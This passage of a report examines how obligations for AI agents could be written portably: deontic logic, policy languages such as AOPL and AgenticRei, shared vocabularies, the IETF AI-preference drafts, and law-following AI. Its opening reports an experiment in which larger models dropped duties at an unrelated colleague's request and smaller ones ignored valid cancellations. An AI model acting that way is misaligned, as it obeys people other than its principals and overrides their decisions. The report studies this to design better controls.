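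The smaller models often failed to act on valid cancellations. When the person who had asked for the promise cancelled it, Qwen3.5-9B still carried it out in 69% of runs, usually after acknowledging the cancellation. Larger models tended to accept a cancellation from anyone. When an unrelated colleague told them to drop the promise, Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%. The colleague's instruction probably didn't cause all of these drops, since the two models also dropped 31% and 17%, respectively, of promises that nobody had cancelled.

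Wei and colleagues then tried two remedies. Adding a paragraph to the instructions explaining who may cancel mostly stopped the larger models from accepting unauthorised cancellations. Having the model record the status of each promise in a ledger nearly eliminated forgotten cancellations in most models. On its own, however, the ledger led models to accept more unauthorised cancellations, because they recorded 42% to 85% of these as valid. With both remedies, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly, compared with 49% with the paragraph alone. The gains for the other models were smaller and could be due to chance.

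These were scripted conversations in a single made-up setting, but the hospital could easily face something similar. If a doctor in another department writes to the firm's agent on day 20 and asks it to keep the records, the agent has to determine whether the deletion duty is still in force and whether this doctor can waive it. The obligation text should name the people who may release the firm from the duty, and the log should record who did so.

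### Duties that begin with a breach

The duty to notify the hospital within 24 hours exists only if the firm has failed to delete the records in time. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation. Such duties are common in contracts, but the standard version of deontic logic handles them badly, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 with an example about a man who ought to help his neighbours:

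```
1. He ought to go and help.                        O(go)
2. It ought to be that, if he goes,
   he tells them he is coming.                     O(go → tell)
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them.   not go → O(not tell)
4. He does not go.                                 not go
```

These four sentences are consistent in ordinary English. In standard deontic logic, however, lines 1 and 2 imply that he ought to tell them, while lines 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. The logic doesn't allow contradictory duties, so the set is inconsistent.

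Rewriting the formulas doesn't help much. If line 3 becomes O(not go → not tell), it follows from line 1. If line 2 becomes go → O(tell), it follows from line 4, because he does not go. Either way, one of the four sentences becomes redundant, although in English each adds something.

The hospital's terms have the same structure. The firm ought to delete the records. It ought to be that, if the firm deletes them, it does not send a notice of failure, since the notice would be false. If the firm doesn't delete them, it ought to send the notice. When the firm fails to delete the records by the deadline, a program using standard deontic logic derives that the firm must both send the notice and not send it.

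Adding dates removes part of the problem. If the deletion duty ends at the start of day 30, when the notice duty begins, the two never overlap. But the hospital probably wants the deletion duty to continue after the deadline, in which case they would overlap.

Wiles adapts an example about holiday cottages from the logicians Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot. It has no dates to help resolve the conflict. A cottage must not have a fence or a dog. If it has a dog, it must have both a fence and a warning sign. Suppose the owner gets a dog. Most people would conclude that she has broken the rules and should now put up a fence and a sign. To reach this result, a program has to set aside the ban on fences while keeping the ban on dogs in force.

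One response is defeasible rules, which hold unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats them. The rule about dogs defeats the general ban, so the owner must put up the fence. But the program may then treat the dog as a permitted exception, as if the rules had allowed guide dogs, and stop reporting a breach. In the hospital's case, a firm could then keep the records forever as long as it sent a notice.

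Some defeasible logics avoid this by recording breaches separately from exceptions, with a construct that means "delete, or failing that, notify". The contract language CL does something similar with its formula O_R(delete). The drafter then has to decide for each such pair of rules whether the second is an exception or a response to a breach. Defeasible conclusions can also change when someone adds a rule, so an agent that has received only some of the rules can't safely act on its conclusions.

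Input/output logic, which treats norms as pairs of conditions and duties, responds differently. Its inventors later added a procedure that leaves out norms whose results can't be true together with the facts, while keeping as many of the others as possible. The outcome can depend on how the drafter divides the text:

| How the drafter writes the ban | Norms left once there is a dog | Duties |
|---|---|---|
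| One norm: "no fence and no dog" | "Fence and sign" | Put up a fence and a sign |
| Two norms: "no fence", "no dog" | Either "no fence" or "fence and sign" | No definite duty about the fence |

In the first row, the single norm can't be true of a cottage with a dog, so the program leaves all of it out, including the ban on fences. In the second row, it leaves out only "no dog", so the ban on fences remains and conflicts with the duty to put one up. A cautious program then returns only what follows from both choices, which doesn't settle whether the owner needs a fence. A lawyer would probably see no difference between the two ways of writing the ban.

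The procedure also removes the ban on dogs from the list of duties, so the program must keep a separate record to report the breach. Wiles thinks formal methods are needed most in cases like this, but his implementation doesn't yet cover them.

### When two authorities disagree

Duties can also conflict when nobody has broken a rule. Suppose a patient sues on day 20 and a court orders the firm to keep the records as evidence. The hospital's terms require deletion before day 30, while the firm's own policy is to keep all data for 90 days. There are three common ways for a program to decide which rule to follow.

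| Method | In this case | What can go wrong between organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation order | The first matching rule in the file wins | Merging the files in a different order changes the result |
| Numerical priority | Court 100, firm 50, hospital 10 | Each organisation chooses its own numbers |
| Explicit rules about rules | "The court order overrides the deletion duty" | Someone must have authority to state this |

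With the numbers in the second row, the firm's internal policy overrides its duty to the hospital. Somebody would probably notice this within one organisation, but the hospital may never see the firm's numbers.

An explicit priority names the two rules and specifies which one prevails, so the auditor can see the choice and ask who made it. This takes more work, because somebody has to find the rules that conflict. Fifty rules form 1,225 pairs, although most pairs never conflict. Priorities can also be circular, with rule A overriding B, B overriding C, and C overriding A. Explicit priority still seems the best of the three methods for a portable language, because it is the only one that records in the text itself which rule prevails.

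The Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), which Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo designed in 2008, uses explicit priorities. An AOPL rule is either strict or defeasible, with the word "normally" marking a defeasible rule. For example:

```
d1: normally permitted(analyse)    if received
d2: normally ¬permitted(analyse)   if patient_objects
prefer(d2, d1)
```

The symbol ¬ means "not". If a patient objects, d2 overrides d1 and the firm may not analyse that patient's record. Without the last line, both rules apply and neither overrides the other, so the program finds two equally good solutions, one in which analysis is permitted and one in which it isn't. Tummala and Inclezan (2025) explain in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* that the act then doesn't count as permitted, prohibited or unregulated. They regard such a policy as badly designed, and their system assumes that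 every policy is unambiguous.

In AOPL, a strict rule always overrides a defeasible rule it conflicts with, but no strict rule can outrank another. If one strict rule permits an act and another forbids it, the program has no solution. This could be a serious limitation when rules come from different organisations, since the hospital and the firm may each consider their own rules strict.

Another conflict arises because AOPL treats permission and obligation separately. The hospital's rules could produce obl(delete) while the court order produces ¬permitted(delete). The firm would then be both required to delete the records and forbidden to, yet the program would report no contradiction. A drafter can add rules that link the two, but a reader in another organisation needs to know whether the drafter did so.

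Tummala and Inclezan extend AOPL with penalties, so that an agent that can't obey every rule can choose the plan with the lowest total penalty. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) uses these penalties in a program that schedules nurses. Understaffing a shift adds 5 points plus one for each missing nurse, so having one nurse on a shift that needs three adds 7. Splitting a nurse's days off adds 3. The program will therefore split someone's days off to avoid an understaffed shift. Breaking even a strict rule only adds a penalty, so the program may break one if every alternative has a higher total.

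The result depends on getting the penalties right. In a driving example by Tummala and Inclezan, failing to stop for pedestrians carries a penalty of 3 on a scale from 1 to 3, and so does entering a street marked "Do not enter". An agent using only those numbers would have no reason to enter the street rather than fail to stop for pedestrians. Tummala and Inclezan acknowledge this and refine the penalties later. Two organisations that shared a policy would also have to agree on the scale, as they would with numerical priorities. The hospital may not want the firm's agent to make decisions about deletion by comparing penalties at all.

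### AgenticRei and existing policy engines

AgenticRei, the policy system that Joshi and colleagues presented in June 2026, applies explicit priorities to AI agents. It builds on Rei, an older policy language by one of AgenticRei's designers. When an agent tries to use a tool or send a message, the system intercepts the attempt and reduces it to an actor, an action and a target. A separate program, not the AI model, checks these against the policy and allows or blocks the action. If the system encounters an error, it blocks the action.

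In AgenticRei, a permission can carry a duty. For instance, a policy might let an agent install software on a company's computers but require it to notify the head of information security by a deadline. If the agent installs something and misses the deadline, the system raises an alarm. The policy can also contain a dispensation, which waives a duty in certain circumstances. In the payments example, the duty to report doesn't apply if the other party belongs to an exempt class.

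Explicit priorities between rules resolve conflicts. For example, one rule forbids an organisation's agents to export regulated data, and another permits the export if the agent has a credential from the compliance authority. A further statement gives the permission priority over the ban. The policy names the authority, so a credential from anyone else has no effect.

In early measurements on one computer, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, which is fast enough to check every action. Most of that time was spent passing messages between programs. But the prototype only simulates credential checks, by comparing the issuer's name with the name in the policy, whereas a real system would verify a cryptographic signature. Joshi and colleagues are still connecting the prototype to A2A and other software that runs agents. They have not yet settled what evidence should count as performing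 a duty.

The payments example shows how hard such policies are to write. According to the accompanying text, payments above a legal threshold must be reported, but the published policy requires a report on every payment that a treasury officer has approved, whatever the amount. The policy also blocks small payments that lack approval, because it forbids everything it doesn't expressly permit and has no rule permitting them. The example is only an illustration, but another organisation that loaded the file would follow the rules as written.

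Joshi and colleagues claim that existing policy languages can't express requirements like these. They compare AgenticRei with Rego, Cedar and XACML, an OASIS access-control standard from 2003.

| Language | Duties | Conflicts between rules |
|---|---|---|
| XACML | Instructions to the software that controls access, such as "log this request" | The author picks a standard method, such as "deny unless a rule permits" |
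| Rego | None built in | The author writes the logic |
| Cedar | None built in | A ban always overrides a permission |
| AgenticRei | Attached to permissions, with waivers | Explicit priorities between named rules |

XACML uses the term "obligation" for an instruction that the access-control software carries out when it handles a request. Such an instruction could make the hospital's system log the transfer of the records, but it has no states for tracking a duty that the firm must perform by day 30.

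For Rego the claim is too strong. A Rego policy can return structured data as well as a yes or no, so an author could write:

```
allow if input.action == "analyse"

duties contains {"act": "delete", "before": "day 30"} if allow
```

When the firm's agent asks to analyse a record, this policy permits the analysis and returns a duty to delete. Another program can then track the deadline, as in AgenticRei, so the two designs are more alike than the claim suggests. Cedar can also express the export example, using an "unless" clause in the ban to exempt agents with the right credential. But whoever wants the exception has to edit the ban itself, which may belong to another department.

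Joshi and colleagues also call such hand-written rules a workaround, which is fairer than saying that these languages can't express duties. The stronger objection is that the workaround isn't portable. Rego's definition determines how a program computes the list called "duties", but not what the list means. The hospital's developers could call it "obligations" instead, or count the deadline from a different day, and no standard would define how the firm's software should read the result. AgenticRei does better here because Rei has a defined term for an obligation, although AgenticRei still leaves the deadline in a comment.

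## How can institutions agree on what the words in an obligation mean?

Suppose the hospital and the firm run the same evaluator with the same text, event log and clock. The evaluator returns "fulfilled" if the firm deletes the records before day 30. On day 20 the firm removes all 1,200 records from its working database, but they remain in its nightly backups, each of which it keeps for 90 days.

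| | Hospital | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "delete" | Remove from the database and the backups | Remove from the database |
| Did it happen before day 30? | No | Yes |
| Verdict | Violated | Fulfilled |

The evaluators disagree because each looks up "delete" in a different list of definitions, not because either made a mistake in logic. The firm will keep the last backup containing the records until around day 110, so it can't comply under the hospital's definition without changing its backup system.

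Other definitions are possible. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has advised that an organisation may leave data in a backup until the system overwrites it, provided it puts the data "beyond use" in the meantime. Under that definition, the verdict would depend on whether the firm could still restore and use the records.

### Shared vocabularies and hierarchies

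A shared vocabulary gives each term a permanent identifier, usually a web address, and a published definition. A policy refers to the identifier instead of an English word. ODRL, the W3C policy language, defines the action "delete" as permanently removing all copies of an asset. That seems to include backups, so the firm in the example would breach an ODRL policy requiring deletion. But a programmer could easily connect the ODRL term to the database's own delete command without reading the definition.

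The Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV) is a much larger list for this field. A W3C community group has developed it since 2018. It has terms for kinds of personal data, purposes, operations on data, the parties involved and the measures that protect the data. Terms from particular laws, such as the GDPR, are in separate extensions, so organisations outside those laws' jurisdictions can use the core. The hospital could use DPV terms in its ODRL policy instead of inventing its own word for "analyse". Nobody has to adopt the DPV, because a community group's report is not a W3C standard.

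The DPV arranges its terms in a class hierarchy in which, for example, erasing and destroying data are both ways of removing it. The conclusions software may draw from the hierarchy depend on the type of rule. A ban on removing data also bans erasing it, but a duty to remove data doesn't require erasing it, because destroying it would also fulfil the duty.

A hierarchy doesn't settle borderline cases, such as whether the table of averages calculated from the records is itself a patient record.

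### A mapping that loses information

Organisations with their own vocabularies rarely want to replace them, so they write a mapping, a table that translates terms from one vocabulary to the other. Suppose the hospital uses "erase" to mean removing data from the database and every backup, and "withdraw" to mean removing it from the database only. The firm has one term, "delete", which means removing data from the database, whether or not it is also removed from the backups.

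The firm then hires a subcontractor that uses the hospital's vocabulary, so somebody has to translate the duty back:

| Hospital's term | Firm's term | Subcontractor's term |
|---|---|---|
| Erase | Delete | Withdraw |
| Withdraw | Delete | Withdraw |

Suppose a hospital requires a firm to erase patient records, and the firm asks its subcontractor to "delete" them. The subcontractor can keep the records in its backups and truthfully report that it has done what it was asked, because "delete" doesn't cover backups. The only safe translation of the hospital's requirement is therefore "withdraw".

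A careful mapping between vocabularies would at least record any meaning lost in translation. SKOS, a W3C standard for describing vocabularies, lets an editor mark a translation as an exact match or as a match to a broader or narrower term. If the editor marks "delete" as broader than "erase", a firm's software can refer the duty to a person before accepting it.

Whether a broader term is acceptable depends on the rule:

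| Rule | Effect of replacing the action with a broader one |
|---|---|
| Obligation | Weaker, because more acts count as performance |
| Prohibition | Stricter, because it forbids more acts |
| Permission | Looser, because it allows more acts |

A mapping that is safe for the hospital's prohibitions may therefore be unsafe for its obligations. A single table of equivalent words isn't enough for a portable language, because how the software should translate a word also depends on the kind of rule it appears in.

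### The IETF's vocabulary for AI preferences

The main current attempt to agree on such words for AI concerns web pages. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, what they may fetch. In January 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, set up the AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group to let websites also say how others may use their content. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) traces the effort partly to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to following such machine-readable preferences.

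The notation is very simple. A site that wants to appear in search results but not in training data could write:

```
train-ai=n, search=y
```

Almost all the difficulty is in defining the categories, which have changed repeatedly:

| Text | Catch-all | Training | Use by a trained system | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Automated Processing | AI Training, Generative AI Training | AI Use | Search |
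| September 2025 | Automated Processing | AI Training, Generative AI Training | None | Search |
| October 2025 (Zürich proposal) | Undecided | Foundation Model Production | AI Output | Search |
| December 2025 | None | Foundation Model Production | None | Search |
| August 2026 | None | AI Model Training | None | Search |
| September 2026 | None | AI Training | AI Use | Search |

Paul Keller of the policy organisation Open Future and Martin Thomson of the browser maker Mozilla edit the vocabulary. The July 2025 version, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2025), arranged its categories in a hierarchy. A site that disallowed Automated Processing also disallowed everything below it, unless it made an exception. Open Future (2026) recalls that even when the group's chairs thought there was enough agreement, participants were still arguing over the catch-all category and whether to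 cover inference, the use of content by an already trained model.

In September 2025, the chairs issued a last call, the stage at which a working group confirms that a text is ready. The subject line of *WG Last Call* (Nottingham, 2025) gave 18 September as the end date. Several participants raised fundamental objections, and the chairs declared in their slides for the next meeting, published by the IETF, that the last call had failed. Many people had joined the group since it last seemed close to agreement, and the chairs wrote that they hadn't realised how strong the disagreements were.

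### From inputs to outputs

The objection that AI is a technique rather than a purpose changed the group's approach the most. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) compares a preference about AI to a preference about whether anyone may process a page with the Python programming language. Search engines use AI at many stages, so a ban on using a page as input to an AI model could remove the page from ordinary search results.

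Suppose the hospital has a public web page about flu vaccines. An input-based category covers any use that feeds the page into an AI model, so it includes both a search engine that uses a model to rank the page and a chatbot that summarises it. An output-based category depends on what the user sees, so it can distinguish the search engine, which shows a link and an excerpt, from the chatbot, which shows a summary that may replace a visit to the page. Most publishers want to allow the search engine's use, and many want to forbid the chatbot's.

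At a meeting in Zürich, the group moved towards categories based on output. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* gives the definitions. "AI Output" covered using a page to generate anything an AI system presents to its users. "Search" covered the same use, but only if the output refers to the page's location and shows only verbatim excerpts.

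A representative of a search company then confirmed that ordinary search depends heavily on training models on the indexed pages, so `search=y` would achieve little if the site also refused all training. The group therefore proposed that each output category include whatever training was necessary to produce that output. This solved the search companies' problem, but it also meant that a site could no longer refuse all training and remain in search results.

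The proposal did not last, and at the next meeting, in November 2025, the group was "back to square one", according to an AI-generated *Session Summary* (IETF, 2025). In December, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) kept only two categories, for foundation models and search. By March 2026, the group had taken many contentious terms out of the vocabulary, according to meeting minutes (IETF, 2026). The chairs now wanted a "minimum viable product", according to another AI-generated *Session Summary* (IETF, 2026).

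The group later restored some of what it had removed. The September 2026 draft by Keller and Thomson (2026) brings back "AI Use", which covers using content as input to a generative model unless the user supplied the content directly. The draft defines this category by the model's input but defines search by the application's purpose. It carries a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus. Cooper reports that by November the group had made progress on training and had mostly agreed on search, at least provisionally, but was still arguing about AI Use.

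### What the participants want

Publishers worry mainly about AI systems that fetch pages to answer a user's question. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record an argument that this kind of crawling is replacing search traffic and reducing visits to small publishers. A system can also damage a publisher's reputation by attributing a wrong answer to it, such as a "Frankenstein" recipe that combines several real ones. Publishers therefore gain little from a vocabulary that covers only training.

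AI developers, some of which also run search engines, want to avoid restrictions on internal processing that users never see. They argued for defining search by how the results look, which leaves them free to choose how to produce those results.

Other participants wanted protection for libraries, universities and people with disabilities. A cautious library might stop archiving a page that carried a "disallow" signal, even where the law allowed archiving. One proposal was to list legitimate reasons for ignoring a preference. Opponents replied that the IETF has no mandate to write copyright exceptions. The December draft included the list, but later drafts do not. Another participant objected to any control over how people use published information, arguing that the open web depends on the freedom to use it.

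Some disputes were about single words. Participants at the April meeting dropped "large" from the definition of the models covered because nobody could say how large a model had to be. In a poll on whether search excerpts must be "verbatim", 75% voted to remove the word, partly so that a search engine could translate an excerpt or read it aloud. Participants also strongly preferred a broad definition of training that covered all AI models, but by August, Keller and Thomson had limited the category to models that generate content.

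### A preference is not a duty

An AIPREF statement has fewer parts than an obligation. It identifies some content, a category of use and the answer "allow" or "disallow". It specifies no duty-holder, deadline or consequence for breach. The September draft lets recipients choose whether to follow a preference, and it doesn't specify how to treat a category that the statement doesn't mention. When two statements conflict, the more restrictive one applies, but a contract that expressly permits a use will probably override both.

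A preference can still gain legal effect from a separate agreement or law. A company that has signed the EU's code of practice has committed to following such preferences, and in some countries a copyright holder can use one to reserve rights. The same `train-ai=n` may therefore bind one company and be only a request to another.

The definitions could also be useful in contracts unrelated to websites. The hospital's terms have a gap about training a model on the records, which the hospital could close by adding a prohibition that uses the AIPREF definition of "AI Training". The prohibition would be binding because the firm agreed to it. The September draft allows other systems to include its terms in a larger data model, but warns against overlapping categories. The vocabulary has no word for deletion, so it would fill only the training gap.

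### One signal and several readings

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a shared way to refuse AI training. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had submitted the design to the IETF that day, and the status page for Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, notes that it has no formal standing there. An example from the draft, which Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* reproduces, refuses training on a whole site except its press kit:

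```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The design takes its definition of training from the AIPREF vocabulary, so all four companies start from the same text. Each company then connects that definition to its own controls in a different way.

Google says it plans to treat the shared signal as a refusal of its existing control, Google-Extended, unless the site has set that control separately, in a post quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*. But Google-Extended governs grounding as well as training. In grounding, Google supplies web pages to its Gemini model while the model is answering a question. Mapping the signal to this broader term makes the prohibition stricter than the publisher intended. A site that only wanted to refuse training could also lose its links in Gemini's answers, according to TechRadar's *Google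 and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*.

Microsoft will add its own, separate preference for grounding. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises to honour the signal for "foundational generative AI training", a phrase TechRadar considers narrower than the draft's definition. OpenAI has not yet published the details, so the difference may be only in wording.

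In Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?*, Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, objected that the companies were using their combined influence to impose an unreviewed draft that falls far short of what publishers need. Cooper also finds it notable that the signal doesn't cover search, given that two of the companies account for almost the whole search market. She expects that the signal may become the standard in practice whatever the working group decides. If it does, a few large companies that read the vocabulary will have decided what part of it means.

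### P3P, a vocabulary that failed

W3C tried a shared vocabulary for promises about data when it approved the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) as a standard in 2002. A website described its privacy practices in a machine-readable policy, and a browser compared the policy with the user's preferences. A site could also send a compact policy, which used short codes to summarise what it did with data from cookies. The code `OUR`, for instance, meant that only the site and its agents received the data.

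Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6, released in 2001, gave sites a strong reason to use the codes. By default, it blocked cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, if they had no compact policy or if their codes described practices that Microsoft considered unsatisfactory. The browser could not check whether the codes were true.

In *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and used software to check them for invalid, missing or contradictory codes. They found errors on 11,176 sites (about 34%), including 21 of the 100 most visited sites and 134 that held a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe. Internet Explorer's default settings allowed cookies from 98% of the sites with invalid policies.

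The software could detect only errors visible in the policies themselves. A site that sent correctly formed codes and then sold its visitors' data would have passed, so the study can't show how many sites described their practices accurately. Some of the errors it found were simple typing mistakes.

Thousands of other sites had copied the same invalid policy. A developer whose cookies stopped working could search for a solution and find a row of codes to paste in. One such row, `CAO PSA OUR`, came from Microsoft's support pages and omitted required information, such as how long the site kept the data. These developers used the codes to make browsers accept their cookies. An accurate policy took more work and might get the cookie blocked, while a false one rarely had consequences.

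P3P, a language for stating websites' privacy policies, required browsers to ignore codes they didn't recognise so that the vocabulary could grow. Internet Explorer checked for unsatisfactory codes, so a policy made up of nonsense passed. Google later sent a compact policy that began "This is not a P3P policy!", and the browser accepted its cookies. Google argued that P3P was out of date and couldn't describe modern web services.

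W3C stopped work on a revised version of P3P in 2006 because too few browser makers supported it. Microsoft removed P3P from its browsers in Windows 10, and W3C declared the standard obsolete in 2018.

AIPREF also requires software to ignore labels it doesn't know, but the incentives are different. Websites using P3P described their own conduct and benefited from false statements. Publishers using AIPREF have little reason to lie because they are stating what they want from others, but AI developers have a reason to read the categories narrowly. An obligation language for agents could have both problems. The firm might declare that its software supports the hospital's definition of "erase" when it doesn't, or it might support the definition but interpret "backup" to exclude copies on employees' laptops.

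### When a definition changes

The AIPREF label `train-ai` has stayed the same since July 2025, but its definition has not. Under three of the drafts, a site that published `train-ai=n` would have refused different things:

| Activity | July 2025 | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small spam filter from nothing | Refused | Not covered | Not covered |
| Train a small image generator from nothing | Refused | Probably not covered | Refused |
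| Adapt a large language model, only to sort spam | Refused | Refused | Not covered |

The last two rows changed places in nine months. A site that had instead used the July 2025 label `all=n` to refuse all automated processing would lose its refusal entirely, because that label no longer exists and software that follows the September 2026 draft has to ignore it. These were drafts, and nobody should have relied on them yet, but the same thing can happen with a finished standard if its editors redefine an existing term.

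Suppose the hospital's terms banned "AI training" in December 2025 without naming a version of the vocabulary, and the firm then adapted a large language model on the patient records solely to sort them by urgency. An evaluator using the December definition would return "violated". After an update to the September definition, it would return "fulfilled" for the same act, even though nobody had changed the terms or the log.

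The parties can prevent this by naming the vocabulary's version in the obligation and including a hash of the vocabulary file, as a Ricardian contract does for its text. The hospital, the firm and an auditor a year later can then all use the definition the parties agreed to. Editors can help by creating a new identifier for each new meaning and never redefining an existing one.

But fixing the version creates extra work. Somebody has to keep the old file available for as long as anyone might dispute the contract. An agent with hundreds of contracts may have to apply several definitions of "delete" at once, and may need mappings between them when it passes a duty on. The published example of the four companies' shared training signal, by contrast, has no version number, so a site that adds those lines can't tell from them which definition a crawler will apply in 2028.

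A fixed definition can also become outdated. If a court decides that a trained model can itself contain personal data, the firm has to follow the ruling even if the vocabulary defines personal data differently. The hospital might want its terms to follow such changes automatically, but the firm could then acquire duties it didn't account for in its price. One compromise is to run the old and new versions on past logs to find which verdicts would change, and keep the old version until both parties accept the new one.

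Even with a fixed version, the parties can disagree about what the definition's words mean. The September 2026 text excludes models used for "exclusively non-generative tasks", even if they write out the reasons for their classifications. If the firm's urgency model also drafts a one-line note for the nurse, the hospital and the firm can disagree about whether the task is still non-generative.

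## If AI systems can read prose, is a formal language still needed?

The hospital could skip the notation and send its terms to the firm's agent in an ordinary paragraph. Current AI models can read the paragraph, put the deadline in a calendar and ask whether "delete" covers the nightly backups. If they do this reliably, much of the work on formulas, vocabularies and default rules may be unnecessary.

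### The case for prose

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes roles, such as government work, should refuse any instruction that would break certain laws, but otherwise stay loyal to whoever deploys them. The agents would follow a broad set of existing laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, as the legislature worded them.

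Earlier writers on law-abiding machines mostly imagined programmers translating a small, fixed set of rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that those writers assumed computers could not interpret open-textured language, and that language models have undermined this assumption. An agent can now search for the relevant statute, reason about it, notice when it changes and consult a lawyer in a hard case. OpenAI and Anthropic already give their models written principles about obeying the law, which suggests they consider the approach workable.

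Prose also lets the hospital's lawyers draft and check the terms without learning a notation, and a court will be able to read them. It copes better with events nobody listed, too. Suppose the firm moves its database to a new cloud provider on day 12, and the old provider keeps a copy. The terms don't mention this, but a reader who understands why the hospital wants the records deleted will know the copy matters. A formula covers the copy only if the drafter thought of such cases. Even Wiles, who favours formal rules, accepts that ambiguity is useful in ordinary language because it lets context supply part of the message.

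The test results that O'Keefe and colleagues cite are mixed. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, but models recalled the right rule only 59.2% of the time. O'Keefe and colleagues rely more on the rate of improvement than on these scores, and models have improved a lot since GPT-4. Recall also matters less for a contract, because the agent can read the text.

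A law-following agent only has to make a reasonable decision about its own conduct. With a portable obligation, the hospital's agent, the firm's agent and an auditor a year later must all reach the same verdict, and reasonable readers can disagree. Better legal reasoning will reduce these disagreements, but it can't remove them when the text supports more than one reading.

### Whose reading counts?

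O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how an agent should decide what an unclear law requires. If it relied on its own judgement, it might act on a conclusion that almost no lawyer shares. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, since this ties its decisions to an existing human authority.

Prediction has limits too, because some rules that bind a government are unlikely ever to come before a court. When predicting a ruling, the agent must also ignore improper ways of winning, such as bribing a judge or hiding evidence, because they don't make an act legal. US federal judges already make similarly restricted predictions when they have to guess how a state's highest court would interpret state law.

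Under this approach, the firm's agent and the hospital's agent would each predict how a court would read "delete". They would probably agree more often than if each relied on its own judgement. If no court had ruled on backups, though, their predictions could still differ.

Having every agent follow the same authority is also dangerous. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single trial judge could change how all law-following agents behave, so a mistaken ruling would do more harm than it does now. They suggest that a panel of judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first.

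Maas and Olasunkanmi extend the idea to states in *Treaty-Following AI*. A state's agents would follow its instructions unless doing so would violate a designated treaty. This arrangement is closer to the hospital's situation, because the parties choose the text together and each wants assurance that the other's agents will keep to it.

Maas and Olasunkanmi consider two ways to settle what the treaty means. The agents could apply the general rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which words have their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Or the treaty could contain its own rules of interpretation and set up a body to decide disputes. The hospital and the firm could similarly name an arbitrator in their terms. The arbitrator would give them a final answer, but only after someone had noticed the disagreement, so on day 20 the two agents would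 still be working from their own readings.

### Do models agree with each other?

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the same rule led GPT-4 to take opposite actions. The model controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. When told that the city was locked down because of a deadly virus, the model shut a couple in the lift to protect them. When told that some time had passed, it released them because keeping them there might do more harm.

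Their main experiment tested whether different models agree about when a chatbot's replies comply with a rule. They adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged the chatbot's replies in real conversations with people, applying all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations and the five most disputed rules to 5,000.

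For 20 of the 56 rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they disagreed in more than 85%.

Unanimity among five judges is a strict test. If each model independently gave an unusual answer 13% of the time, all five would agree in only about half of the conversations. Two such models, one for the hospital and one for the firm, would disagree in about 23% of them. That rate is far too high for a contract, but much less alarming than the headline figure.

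He and colleagues measure the amount of disagreement with entropy. If p(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y, then:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

With two possible verdicts, H is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. A 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split gives 0.97.

They then tried to reduce H in two ways. One was to tell the judges how to interpret the rule. They wrote 12 instructions modelled on the principles courts use to interpret statutes. A "narrow" instruction keeps the judge close to the rule's words, while a "broad" one favours its purpose. For the hospital's terms, a narrow reading of "records" might exclude a table of averages calculated from them, and a broad one might include it. On the five most disputed rules, giving the judges no instruction produced the most disagreement or close to it. Many of the instructions helped with a rule about not making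 assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. One model proposed new wordings, and another judged replies under each wording 12 times, once with each instruction. In one version, the rewriting model's reward rose as the 12 judgments came closer to agreement and fell as it changed more of the text. The rule "minimize overall threats to humanity" became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and its average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. An average of 0.413 would result if one of the 12 judgments differed from the rest in every conversation, and 0.033 if that happened in about one conversation in 13.

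All 12 readings came from one model, so this result doesn't show that different models would agree on the new wording. Rewriting can also change what a rule requires. One rewrite turned an obligation to "discourage and oppose" torture into a prohibition on replies that "promote or condone" it. A reply that never mentions torture satisfies the new rule but may break the old one. Most of the seven people who compared the best rewritten rules with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning, but a contract lawyer might be stricter.

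These rules are much vaguer than most contract terms. Models would probably agree far more often about whether the firm deleted the records before day 30 than about whether a reply shows a desire for humanity's benefit. The study is therefore better evidence about words such as "reasonable" or "undue" than about dates and amounts. It also doesn't show that people would agree more often than models.

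A formal language would separate such words from the rest of the obligation, so that two evaluators could agree on everything else and report exactly where they differ. It would not resolve their disputes about the words themselves.

### Translating prose into formal rules

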